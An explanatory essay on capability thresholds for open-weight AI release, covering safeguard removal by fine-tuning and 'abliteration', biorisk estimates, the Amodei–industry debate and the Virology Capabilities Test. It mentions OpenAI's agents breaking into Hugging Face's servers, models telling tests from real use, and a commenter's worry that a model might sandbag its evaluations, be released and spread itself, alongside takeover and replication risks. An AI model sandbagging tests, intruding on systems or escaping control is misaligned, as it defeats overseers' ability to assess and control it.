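# Capability thresholds for the risk of releasing open-weight AI models

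## Open weights and the idea of a capability threshold

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and modify. People can use a closed model only through an interface its developer controls, such as a chatbot page. Meta, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others have published the weights of some of their models. Many people who accept these releases expect to stop accepting them once models can do certain dangerous things. A capability threshold is an attempt to specify those things in advance.

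A model's weights are the numbers inside it, billions of them in a large model. Training adjusts them over many examples until the model turns inputs into useful outputs, so the finished weights hold what the model has learned. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies. Fine-tuning, which is further training of the finished weights on a smaller set of data, costs far less. Open-weight is a narrower term than open source. Most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data, and some attach licence conditions, as Meta does with its Llama models. The weights are what matter for misuse, because a person planning an attack doesn't need the training data and will ignore the licence.

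### What publishing the weights changes

Three facts set open release apart: nobody can undo it, users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot see what people do with the model. (Safeguards here means refusal training, filters, monitoring and account controls, all of which developers use to stop harmful use.)

Two OpenAI releases from 2025 illustrate the first fact. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month by the count of Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Had that model shown a comparable fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people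 to switch. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a file down, which does stop casual users, but copies survive elsewhere. The company Mistral AI released one model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls, as NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) recounts. (NTIA is the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department.)

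Anyone who has a model's weights can easily remove its safeguards. Filters that check prompts and answers are separate programs, so a user who runs the model at home can leave them out. Refusals come from the weights, but a user can undo them by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples or by modifying it to stop refusing requests, a technique called "abliteration". CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under that search term. Users of closed models also get around safeguards by "jailbreaking", or wording a request so that the model answers despite its training, but the developer can then fix the weakness for everyone at once.

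Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so tamper-resistance can only make them harder to remove. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is a more promising defence. Bengio and colleagues report that this can withstand malicious fine-tuning ten times better than defences added after training. It is unclear how widely filtering works. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which it greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological risks and another in which it had little effect on gpt-oss. They leave open whether filtering can work where harmful and useful skills overlap as closely as they do in attacking and defending computers.

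In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had used its closed model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts, which it could do partly because it oversees the system Claude runs on. When a group runs an open model on its own hardware, the developer has no record of that use. Nobody can count how often people have misused open models, so the small number of known disasters from past releases is weaker evidence of their safety than it seems.

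The same freedoms are the reason to publish weights. Small teams can adapt a model to a neglected language, outside researchers can study it, and a hospital can use it without sending patient data to another company. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face investigated with open-weight models because Claude's safeguards had flagged the company's reverse engineering as an attack. That month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers in a letter not to prohibit open weights. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

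### Safe now, unsafe later

A US government report endorsed this idea in July 2024. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had asked for advice on powerful models with public weights, and NTIA gathered 332 public comments before answering. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions but did not rule out a future need for them. It advised the government to watch for specific dangers, set thresholds for each, and consider restricting weights if a threshold was crossed and the added risk substantially outweighed the benefit. The order's definition of a "dual-use" model already listed three dangers: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control.

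Bengio and colleagues write that the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk for models that are "not capable enough to be dangerous", depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

In 2024, NTIA could state that no model, open or closed, gave more help with such weapons than the internet did. But in 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Abilities that appear first in closed models tend to reach open ones later, and NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway", the time a government has to prepare. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the general gap at under a year. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) describes an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute that found the gap in hacking has since narrowed. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai announced that it would hold back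 the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

A capability threshold that mentions only the model leaves out part of what the decision depends on. A sample decision grid in NTIA's appendix, offered only as a template, illustrates this. Its two axes are the education a person would need to make a weapon with a model's help and how hard the materials are to buy. For a person with a specialised master's degree, the suggested response is to restrict either the models or the materials if suppliers face light rules, and to do nothing if they face heavy rules, even though the model's ability is the same in both cases.

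### The terms

A capability threshold is a stated ability that calls for stronger safeguards or a different release decision once a model has it, such as the ability to guide someone with a basic science education through making a known pathogen. A risk threshold is a stated level of expected harm, for instance that a release must not raise the yearly chance of an attack with a thousand deaths by more than one in a million. Risk thresholds are closer to what people care about, but nobody can estimate such numbers reliably. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes capability thresholds as a compromise, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and are a better guide to it than training compute. Model size has also proved a poor guide. The Biden order's definition started at tens of billions of parameters,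 but by the time NTIA reported, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion was beating the older Llama 2 with 70 billion on a number of tests.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that lists capability thresholds and what follows when a model reaches one. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. OpenAI's framework, as worded in May 2025, had a "High" level for models that give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, and a "Critical" level above it. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer usually has to test it further or add safeguards. That can work for a closed model, but most of those safeguards will not hold on an open one, so the developer has to use the same threshold for the much weightier decision of whether to publish the model at all. Few of the people who drafted these thresholds had only that decision in mind.

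Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the other tools they have. If 10 of 50 novices complete a laboratory procedure with the internet alone, and 20 of another 50 complete it with the internet and the model, the uplift is 20 percentage points. The figure depends on the baseline, and as of May 2025 developers used different ones. OpenAI compared its models with the tools of 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with whatever else was publicly available. Moving the baseline forward each year can hide a steady rise in what models can do, while a fixed baseline becomes less representative of the tools attackers have.

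Elicitation is the prompting, tools or training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. For example, OpenAI fine-tuned copies of gpt-oss as an attacker might, and reported that even these copies did not reach its High level. A test without elicitation measures how the model behaves when it is released, but others can modify open weights after that.

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow. An open model that writes fraudulent emails no better than last year's open models adds almost none. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, from other technology such as search engines, and from weights already public. This comparison keeps open models from being treated more strictly than equally risky alternatives. But Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions build up. If each of twenty releases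 raised some risk by 5 percent over the one before, the risk would end at more than two and a half times its starting level, even though no single release would have looked alarming.

### Four candidates and four questions

Four capabilities come up most often as the point at which open release should stop:

- expert laboratory troubleshooting and help with biological weapons
- autonomous cyber intrusion, in which a model breaks into computer systems without human help
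- autonomous replication, in which a model runs copies of itself, pays for them and keeps them going
- automation of AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and engineers

Some frameworks also list chemical weapons, often in the same sentence as biological ones, and mass persuasion.

A proposal in Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* would set stricter release conditions for models in higher capability tiers. Any such scheme needs thresholds that can decide actual cases, and four questions help identify which thresholds can.

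1. Would two assessors agree on whether a model has the ability? The thresholds for biological weapons mostly turn on "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers must use their own judgement about what those words mean.
2. Can anyone test for it before release? With open weights there is no later chance to act on a bad result. Bengio and colleagues find that reliable testing has become harder, because models more often tell a test from real use.
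3. Does the test result track real harm? A model may pass a written exam on pathogens while the person using it still lacks a laboratory, materials and practised hands. How test scores translate into risk remains an open question even for the developers who run the tests.
4. Does open release make the difference, or the model's existence? If people can get the same help from a closed model, or from weights already public, withholding one more set of weights prevents little.

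Consider how a deliberately vague threshold fares: "the model helps with hacking".

One assessor would say that a model meets this threshold if it can draft a convincing fraudulent email, while another would require it to find an unknown flaw in a program and write working code to exploit it. On the looser reading, models met the threshold years ago, since NTIA noted in 2024 that Llama 2 may have helped attackers obtain employees' login details.

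Testing is possible, but the wording doesn't specify which test to run or what score would cross the threshold. A developer could use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text, and could choose easy or hard ones to get the result it wanted.

Puzzle scores are also only weakly linked to harm. Attackers already have free tools such as Metasploit, a kit that security staff use to imitate break-ins, and NTIA thought that some hackers might not bother to rebuild their methods around AI. Defenders benefit from the same skill, so higher puzzle scores could accompany more successful attacks, or fewer if defenders start using the models sooner.

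Whether open release matters depends on the kind of hacking. A single fraudulent email looks much like ordinary business writing, so a closed model may well produce one without anyone noticing. A long intrusion takes many requests, and a developer monitoring its own service has some chance of spotting and blocking them, but it loses that chance if it publishes the weights.

A narrower threshold might be met if the model, with its safeguards removed and no human help, takes over a simulated company network of 50 machines in at least five of ten attempts. Two assessors could run that test before release and would probably agree on the result. They would still not know how the model would do against a real company whose staff were watching its network, or how many attackers could already get the same help elsewhere.

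## The argument that a capability can make open release unsafe

People who accept open weights now but expect to oppose them later rely on an argument with four premises:

1. The new ability lets some people do grave harm that they could not do before.
2. A closed release of the same model would largely prevent that harm.
3. An open release would not.
4. The added harm outweighs the added benefits of openness.

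*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, argues that the risks of publishing some future models may be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits, and that developers should in that case keep the weights private, at least at first.

The first three premises are matters of degree. For example, a closed release might prevent nine-tenths of the harm or only a third of it, and that fraction determines how much harm is left to weigh in the fourth premise.

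### Objections to the premises

One reason to doubt the first premise is that a model supplies only part of what an attacker needs. Someone who wants to start an epidemic has to choose a virus, obtain its genetic material, build it, avoid the police and release it. Many of the experts whom Righetti (2025) interviewed for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* compared these obstacles to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but if one is removed, the others still stop some attempts. Righetti replies by estimating how many people could get past all of them. He estimates that about 89,000 people today could build a known virus and overcome the practical obstacles. If AI raised the share of science graduates who could make an influenza virus from 1 percent to 11 percent, and also helped them draw up workable plans, the number would be about 981,000. Experts disagree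 about some of his inputs by orders of magnitude, but the premise requires only that the increase be large.

The second premise assumes that closed models stay closed. The programmer known as antirez, replying to Amodei in July 2026, pointed out that a closed model is only a few terabytes of data, so one insider with the wrong goals could leak it. He thinks leaks are the real danger, since developers publish open models after testing them and after comparable closed models have been on sale for a while. He is right that a closed model needs strong security, but publishing a model is certain to make its weights available to everyone, while a leak may never happen.

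*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell back to 0.4 percent if the most advanced models had to be closed and protected against jailbreaks, and the law also required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders. Because the 0.4 percent estimate assumes all these safeguards together, it doesn't show how much closed weights would reduce the risk if suppliers went on selling DNA without checks.

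Against the third premise, antirez argues that a developer can leave dangerous branches of science out of the training data. A user could paste virology papers into the prompt, but a model can take in only so much text at once, and he thinks this limit is a strong protection. If he is right, such a model lacks the dangerous ability, and the argument doesn't apply to it. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* notes that bad actors have access to open models by default, so the premise is hard to deny for a model that has the ability.

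Premise four is the most contested, because the benefits of openness are hard to measure. Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) calls open weights the only way an AI can truly be its user's property. Alexander thinks this could decide whether people are independent or live under a few companies' rules if AI becomes central to economic life. antirez adds that slower progress in medicine also leads to deaths, though nobody sees them. The reply is that a closed release would deliver much of this anyway. A laboratory that rents a model to search for drugs gets most of the medical value without holding the weights, so only the benefits that a closed release can't provide should count in favor of openness. There are also options between fully open and fully closed release, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) rejects the choice between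 "open" and "closed" as too crude.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research quantified the fourth premise in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025). Anthropic had just announced that it could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, and it was mainly worried about biological weapons. Greenblatt asked what would happen if a model with that ability were released with open weights.

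He guessed that it would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which every such model is closed and has good safeguards. This is an average over possible futures, with no deaths in most years and millions in a rare year.

Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. Expected deaths are the yearly chance multiplied by the toll, so the chance his figure implies is

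100,000 ÷ 30,000,000 = 0.33 percent a year,

or about one in 300. Yet Greenblatt writes that open release would raise the chance by "somewhat more than 0.1%". Exactly 0.1 percent would give 30,000 deaths, less than a third of his total. He may have meant "somewhat more" loosely. Or he may have had a higher average toll in mind, since he notes that a few enormous pandemics account for much of the harm. With a chance of 0.15 percent, the average pandemic would have to kill 67 million people to reach his total. He calls the estimate quite uncertain, mainly because it depends on how many at least slightly competent bioterrorists there are.

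Greenblatt then values each life at 1 million to 10 million dollars, which he thinks is reasonable once the wider economic damage of a pandemic is included. The yearly cost is 100 billion to 1 trillion dollars, or roughly 0.1 to 1 percent of world output. To offset this cost, an open release would have to produce that much more benefit than a closed release of the same model, which he doubts it would. If these were the only considerations, he would judge the open release harmful.

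The table below applies his method to other inputs. The last column is based on world output of 100 trillion dollars a year, the figure his percentages imply.

| Inputs | Extra deaths a year | Cost at $1 million to $10 million a life | Gain in world output needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's total (0.33% chance, 30 million deaths) | 100,000 | $100 billion to $1 trillion | 0.1% to 1% |
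| A chance of exactly 0.1%, 30 million deaths | 30,000 | $30 billion to $300 billion | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| Righetti's model, lone attackers only | 12,000 | $12 billion to $120 billion | 0.01% to 0.12% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts (1.2 points), 30 million deaths | 360,000 | $360 billion to $3.6 trillion | 0.36% to 3.6% |

Righetti's figure covers attackers working alone or in groups of up to five, with AI help in the laboratory and in planning. He expects a larger rise in the yearly chance than Greenblatt does, from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, but many fewer deaths. One reason is that he counts any outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people and takes 2.5 million as the central toll. Another is that he reports the median of many simulations, which is lower than the mean when a few results are enormous. His 90 percent range with AI help is 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year, which includes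 Greenblatt's guess. If AI also helped attackers find new viruses, Righetti's increase would be about 50,000 deaths.

The last row uses the experts' forecast for a world in which AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. They put the yearly risk in that world at 1.5 percent, up from 0.3 percent. Multiplying the increase by COVID's death toll probably overstates the deaths, because the forecast covers any epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. If each one killed only 100,000, the increase in risk would mean an average of 1,200 more deaths a year.

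Economic grounds alone could support either releasing the weights or withholding them. Cheaper and more adaptable AI might well provide a gain of $12 billion a year, but $3.6 trillion is far more than any likely benefit of having the weights as well as the service.

The harm from open release also depends on how many of the deaths would happen without it. If poorly guarded closed models would cause half of the extra deaths anyway, open release adds 50,000 a year instead of 100,000. Greenblatt suspected in June 2025 that companies were already selling closed models with this ability and without the relevant safeguards, and he put the chance that this was true of OpenAI's o3 at perhaps 35 percent. He guesses that removing virology from an open model's training data might cut the risk to a half or a third, though a determined attacker could train the model on that material afterwards. He thinks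 strict screening of DNA orders could eliminate most of the risk at this level of ability.

### Why he still leans towards release

Despite these deaths, Greenblatt thinks such a release would probably be net positive because it would reduce a much larger danger. He puts the chance that AI systems take over from humans at roughly 30 percent, and expects perhaps 20 percent of people to die from takeover and other AI-related causes. Open weights help researchers outside the big companies work on preventing takeover, because they can fine-tune a model however they like, study a version that doesn't refuse, and examine its internal workings. He also expects open models to make the public more aware of what AI can do.

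Even a tiny benefit can outweigh the harm. With a world population of 8.2 billion, a 20 percent risk amounts to about 1.6 billion expected deaths. Preventing 100,000 of them would require lowering the risk to 19.9988 percent. Even offsetting the 360,000 deaths in the table's last row would require a reduction of less than 0.005 percentage points for each year the model is available.

But an equally small effect in the wrong direction would double the harm. Greenblatt accepts that open weights could also help outsiders make AI more powerful in general, which he thinks is probably bad. He believes the good effect is larger but doesn't try to justify this fully, since it depends on hard questions about the value of a little more safety research. His conclusion therefore depends much less on bioterrorism than on whether the net effect is good or bad, which nobody has measured.

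Whether the trade is worth making also depends on how seriously one takes the danger of takeover. Someone who expected AI to kill 0.1 percent of people would be weighing the same 100,000 deaths against 8.2 million. Each year of open availability would then have to remove more than a hundredth of the total danger, which is a large effect for one model to have. Greenblatt himself says the trade probably wouldn't be worth making if he expected governments and companies to handle future risks well. The benefit would also be much smaller if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

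He doesn't campaign for these releases, which he describes as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. He thinks a company would be acting aggressively if it published such a model without a decision from an impartial and legitimate body. But he advises people whose main concern is takeover not to campaign against the releases either, partly because open models are popular and the fight would use up a lot of their resources. He would hold companies to the promises they have already made and press them to test their models honestly.

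### Where he would stop

Greenblatt thinks open release will probably become harmful once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 1.5 times or replicate autonomously. He gives little argument for these thresholds, but they are consistent with how he weighs benefits and harms. He tolerates the deaths from bioterrorism because he thinks open weights lower the risk of takeover, which is the largest benefit he counts. A model that speeds up AI research would let many more groups build powerful systems sooner, and one that can keep copies of itself running might escape everyone's control. Publishing either kind of model would probably raise the risk of takeover instead of lowering it.

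He also proposes a third threshold, with less confidence, for models that significantly speed up research into new biological weapons. Expected deaths rise steeply at that level, and DNA screening would no longer remove most of the risk. He may be less sure because the benefit to safety research would still count in favor of release.

Greenblatt would therefore accept the open release of models that cross the biological threshold companies usually watch most closely, but not of models that cross thresholds concerning AI itself. Someone who gives little weight to AI takeover should do the reverse and oppose release once a model can help amateurs with biological weapons. The two could agree on every measurement of a model and still disagree about whether to release it.

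All of his thresholds could change. If researchers basically solved the problem of misaligned AI, he might come to favour open release of very capable models, depending on the state of biological defence. He also opposes any release that would reveal major algorithmic advances to competitors who don't have them yet, whatever the model can do. He suspects that large companies and governments will mostly stop wanting to publish weights at these capability levels, though they might underestimate how capable a model is.

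### What commenters disputed

In a comment on the post, Vasco Grilo compared the 100,000 deaths with the toll of past epidemics. From the record since 1900, he estimated that epidemics kill an average of 2.36 million people a year, so Greenblatt's figure would be an increase of about 4 percent. He had little idea whether that was too low or too high. Another reader thought the 0.1 percent was too low.

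Another reader doubted that there are enough capable terrorists. The security writer Bruce Schneier once held a contest for ideas about how terrorists could do great damage with few resources. Entrants proposed plenty, none of which needed a biological weapon, yet hardly anyone carries out attacks designed to do the most damage possible. Greenblatt agreed that this lowers the risk substantially. But he thought nobody could confidently rule out slightly competent attempts, and his probability estimates were low enough that a few such attempts would justify them.

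Such people may be very rare. Righetti's model assumes that for every 100 million science graduates able to build a virus, three would try in a given year, or six with AI help because success would look more likely. Across all groups, his inputs with AI imply roughly one attack every twenty years, and about one in five attacks would grow into an epidemic. Changing one input at a time has a limited effect. If a tenth of science graduates could build a virus but those able to were no more likely to try, expected deaths would stay under 10,000 a year. If one in a million of those able to build one tried each year but the share with the skill didn't grow, expected deaths would stay under 33,000 a year. With both changes, they would exceed 100,000.

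This gives some support to Greenblatt's worry that one widely reported attack could lead others to attempt AI-assisted bioterrorism, just as mass shootings in the United States have inspired imitators. Tests of a model's abilities cannot measure this risk of imitation.

One commenter reported that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models, such as DeepSeek's R1, and worked mostly with much smaller ones. If so, developers could preserve most of the research benefit by publishing small models and keeping the largest closed. Dangerous abilities reach small models later, and removing biology from their training data costs less commercially. Others replied that researchers do use models with 70 billion parameters and will probably use larger ones as the tools improve. The first commenter's point is a serious problem for Greenblatt's verdict, because the benefit he relies on has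 to come from the dangerous model itself.

A capability threshold gives no protection against a model that can hide that it has reached the threshold. One reader worried that a dangerous model might deliberately do badly in its developer's tests, be released as safe, and then spread on its own.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Greenblatt counts what attackers and safety researchers would gain from open weights. Many supporters of open release think he leaves out the many users who defend against attacks.

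The companies behind the open letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, made this case. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* attributes the campaign to the arrival of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. The first version of the letter had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. According to Microsoft, more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, including OpenAI and Google.

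The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights, but they write that when attackers use advanced AI, "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities". They argue that open models let many teams find and repair weaknesses, while closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They also argue that if people rely on a few closed models, a single failure would do great damage. Hugging Face had trouble with Claude's safeguards during its own investigation in July, which supports their argument that defenders need access.

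Three days later Amodei replied in a statement published by Anthropic. He denied ever asking for a ban on open weights, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also agreed that they widen access and give customers more control, but disputed that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He fears that a capable model might let attackers quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years at best. His example of such a defence was Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to produce COVID-19 vaccines.

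The difference between software and biology supports this. A model that finds a flaw in a program can also help fix it, and a company can send the fix to millions of machines within days. GLM-5.3 and other open models with strong hacking skills are beginning to test whether defenders keep up in practice. A vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and administered, and a better model speeds up only some of those steps. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that people can strengthen their infrastructure but human bodies remain a roughly fixed and very vulnerable target. The post nevertheless takes a strong presumption in favour of open source, and argues that people easily worry too much about terrorists compared with hostile states.

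Defenders against biological attack could use open models too. A DNA supplier, for example, might want to ask how a terrorist would disguise an order, and a closed model may refuse to answer. But the supplier could get that help through a special arrangement with the closed model's developer, without the weights being public. The letter discusses attackers only in cybersecurity and never mentions biology. Its argument that open models help defenders is strongest for hacking, and it gives little reason to publish a model that can help make a pandemic virus.

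Amodei wants to settle the question with mandatory tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. He says testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. Tests can measure what a model does, and trials with volunteers can measure how much it helps them. But the balance between attackers and defenders also depends on how quickly hospitals would respond to an outbreak and how many people would attempt an attack, which neither method can establish. Amodei also doesn't state what test result should stop an open release. Alexander complains about this gap because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

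Both sides have money at stake. Companies like Anthropic sell access to closed models, and chipmakers like Nvidia gain when more people run their own models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. But commercial interest doesn't explain everyone's position, since OpenAI and Google signed even though they also sell closed models.

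### Waiting for the first disaster

The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which would mean acting after damage rather than at a threshold set in advance. Alexander, who gives the fullest defence of waiting, argues that governments hate to prepare for disasters but react strongly once one has begun. He expects AI to make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first AI-assisted attack will probably be small. He notes that the median death toll is zero among the attacks by non-state groups that Wikipedia lists as bioterrorism incidents. With AI's help, he suggests, an attacker's anthrax letters might kill two people instead of one, and governments would then ban open weights before anything worse happened.

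But a ban cannot recall open-weight models already in circulation, so Alexander's plan works only if a small attack comes while the published models are still weak. He grants that one might not come in time, because bioterrorism is so rare and AI advances so quickly. At Righetti's rate of one virus attack every twenty years, the chance of seeing any in a given two-year period is about 10 percent, and two years is a long time in AI development. Alexander, however, expects attacks to become more frequent as they become more effective, and thinks hacking alone will raise the alarm.

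He may well be right about hacking, where attacks are common and most of the damage can be repaired. But a wave of hacking would be little evidence of whether the same models could help someone make a virus, and a government that waited for a warning about biological risks might not get one before the first pandemic.

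## Expert laboratory troubleshooting and tacit knowledge

Setting a biological threshold before the first disaster requires choosing an ability to measure. A common choice is laboratory troubleshooting, which means working out why an experiment failed and what to try next. Scientists learn this mostly through practice. Several scholars of weapons programmes think a lack of such practice, more than secrecy about methods, has kept biological weapons out of reach. If they are right, a model that troubleshoots like an expert could weaken that barrier.

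### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Tacit knowledge is skill learned by practice that written instructions do not fully convey. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, named the idea. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." One of his examples was that people can recognise a face among a thousand others without being able to say how.

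In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded from published papers alone, and the groups that built a working laser had all dealt directly with people who already had one. Collins later divided tacit knowledge into relational knowledge, which people could write down but haven't; somatic knowledge, which is physical skill, such as riding a bicycle; and collective knowledge, which belongs to a community, such as how to drive in a particular country's traffic. The distinction matters for AI because a language model might piece together relational knowledge from scattered text, but it can't give anyone the physical skill to do laboratory work.

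Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea of tacit knowledge to nuclear weapons in 1995. They interviewed American weapons designers and argued that the work depends on judgement that older designers pass on to younger ones. They suggested that if designing and testing stopped for long enough, that judgement could die out and the weapons would in a sense be "uninvented". Kathleen Vogel made a similar case for biology. She studied a laboratory that had built a virus from synthetic DNA and found that the work relied on craft skills, although the published paper made it look like a recipe.

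Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University gives the fullest account of biological weapons programmes. Her main Soviet example in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* is an anthrax weapon that a Russian institute designed and a plant in Kazakhstan had to produce. The plant received detailed protocols and samples but still needed five years to produce the weapon. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to local conditions took three more years, and the product still differed from the original.

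The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of terrorists who lacked this knowledge. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* recounts that the cult had about a billion dollars and a staff that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. It sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop, and nobody was harmed. Olvera blames a series of mistakes, and thinks someone with experience of the step involved might have caught each one.

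Neither the Soviet case nor Aum's proves that tacit knowledge is decisive. Military production is harder than what a small group would attempt, so the Soviet delays may overstate the barrier to terrorists. One of Olvera's readers attributed Aum's failure to exceptional incompetence and pointed to the Rajneeshee cult's 1984 attack in Oregon, which was more methodical and made hundreds of people ill.

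In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reject the idea that the need for tacit knowledge is reassuring. Their counterexample is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. But chemistry may tolerate more error than biology. Olvera notes that trace contamination seldom matters in chemistry, whereas a single stray bacterium can multiply and take over a culture within hours.

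Brent and McKelvey also questioned three models from 2024, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. They judged the guidance accurate and concluded that models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. But their evidence is a set of written dialogues, and Ouagrham-Gormley argues that accurate documents were not enough for the Soviet plant.

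### The threshold claim

The Soviet case also suggests why an AI adviser might matter, because the plant's staff had the documents but no one who could tell them what they were doing wrong. If anyone could describe a failed experiment to a model and learn what went wrong, they might no longer need years of training.

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* warns that public AI systems "now risk turning amateurs into capable threat actors". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote more cautiously of a "real possibility" that knowledge barriers will erode. Their open letter, described in The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, asked Congress to require screening of DNA orders. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a risk report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, cites a hypothesis that troubleshooting help would significantly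 benefit highly skilled people as well as novices. If so, a threshold that mentions only novices may miss part of the danger.

Troubleshooting, like a long cyber intrusion, takes many requests, so the developer of a closed model would have repeated chances to notice a suspicious project. Releasing the weights removes those chances, because users can run the model where the developer can't see their requests.

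### The Virology Capabilities Test

Jasper Götting and colleagues introduced the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025 to measure this ability. Each question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and the model must work out what went wrong or what to do next. Most earlier tests of models' biological knowledge resembled school exams.

The virology test's questions came from 68 virologists, according to *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* by SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organisation whose staff led the project. Each virologist had at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was nearly six. They wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left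 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. The test covers methods that could serve both medicine and weapons, but leaves out a small amount of material that SecureBio considered too hazardous.

To get a human score, SecureBio gave virologists only questions that matched their declared specialities. With internet access, they averaged 22.1 percent. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent on the whole test and beat 94 percent of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. If the threshold had been the median virologist's score, a model would have crossed it more than a year before the test was published.

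An average of 22 percent looks strangely low for experts answering questions about their own field. Much of the reason may be the scoring. In the multiple-choice format, each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every correct statement and no incorrect one. Suppose a question has six statements, and someone judges each of them correctly 78 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting the whole question right is

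0.78⁶ ≈ 0.23,

which is about the experts' average. Someone who judged each statement correctly 90 percent of the time would score 0.90⁶ ≈ 0.53. A fairly modest advantage on each statement can therefore more than double the score. A model with twice the experts' score doesn't necessarily give advice that is twice as good.

SecureBio also suggests that the models may do well because they have absorbed the views of many specialists from papers, patents and online forums. The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and individual experts were worse than expected at identifying that consensus. In a few cases the models consistently disagreed with the key, which led SecureBio to ask how to measure progress once expert opinion is no longer reliable.

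### Where the newest models stand

In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, a closed OpenAI model, with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. The model scored 52.0 percent on the full VCT and outperformed every expert who had taken the test. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before.

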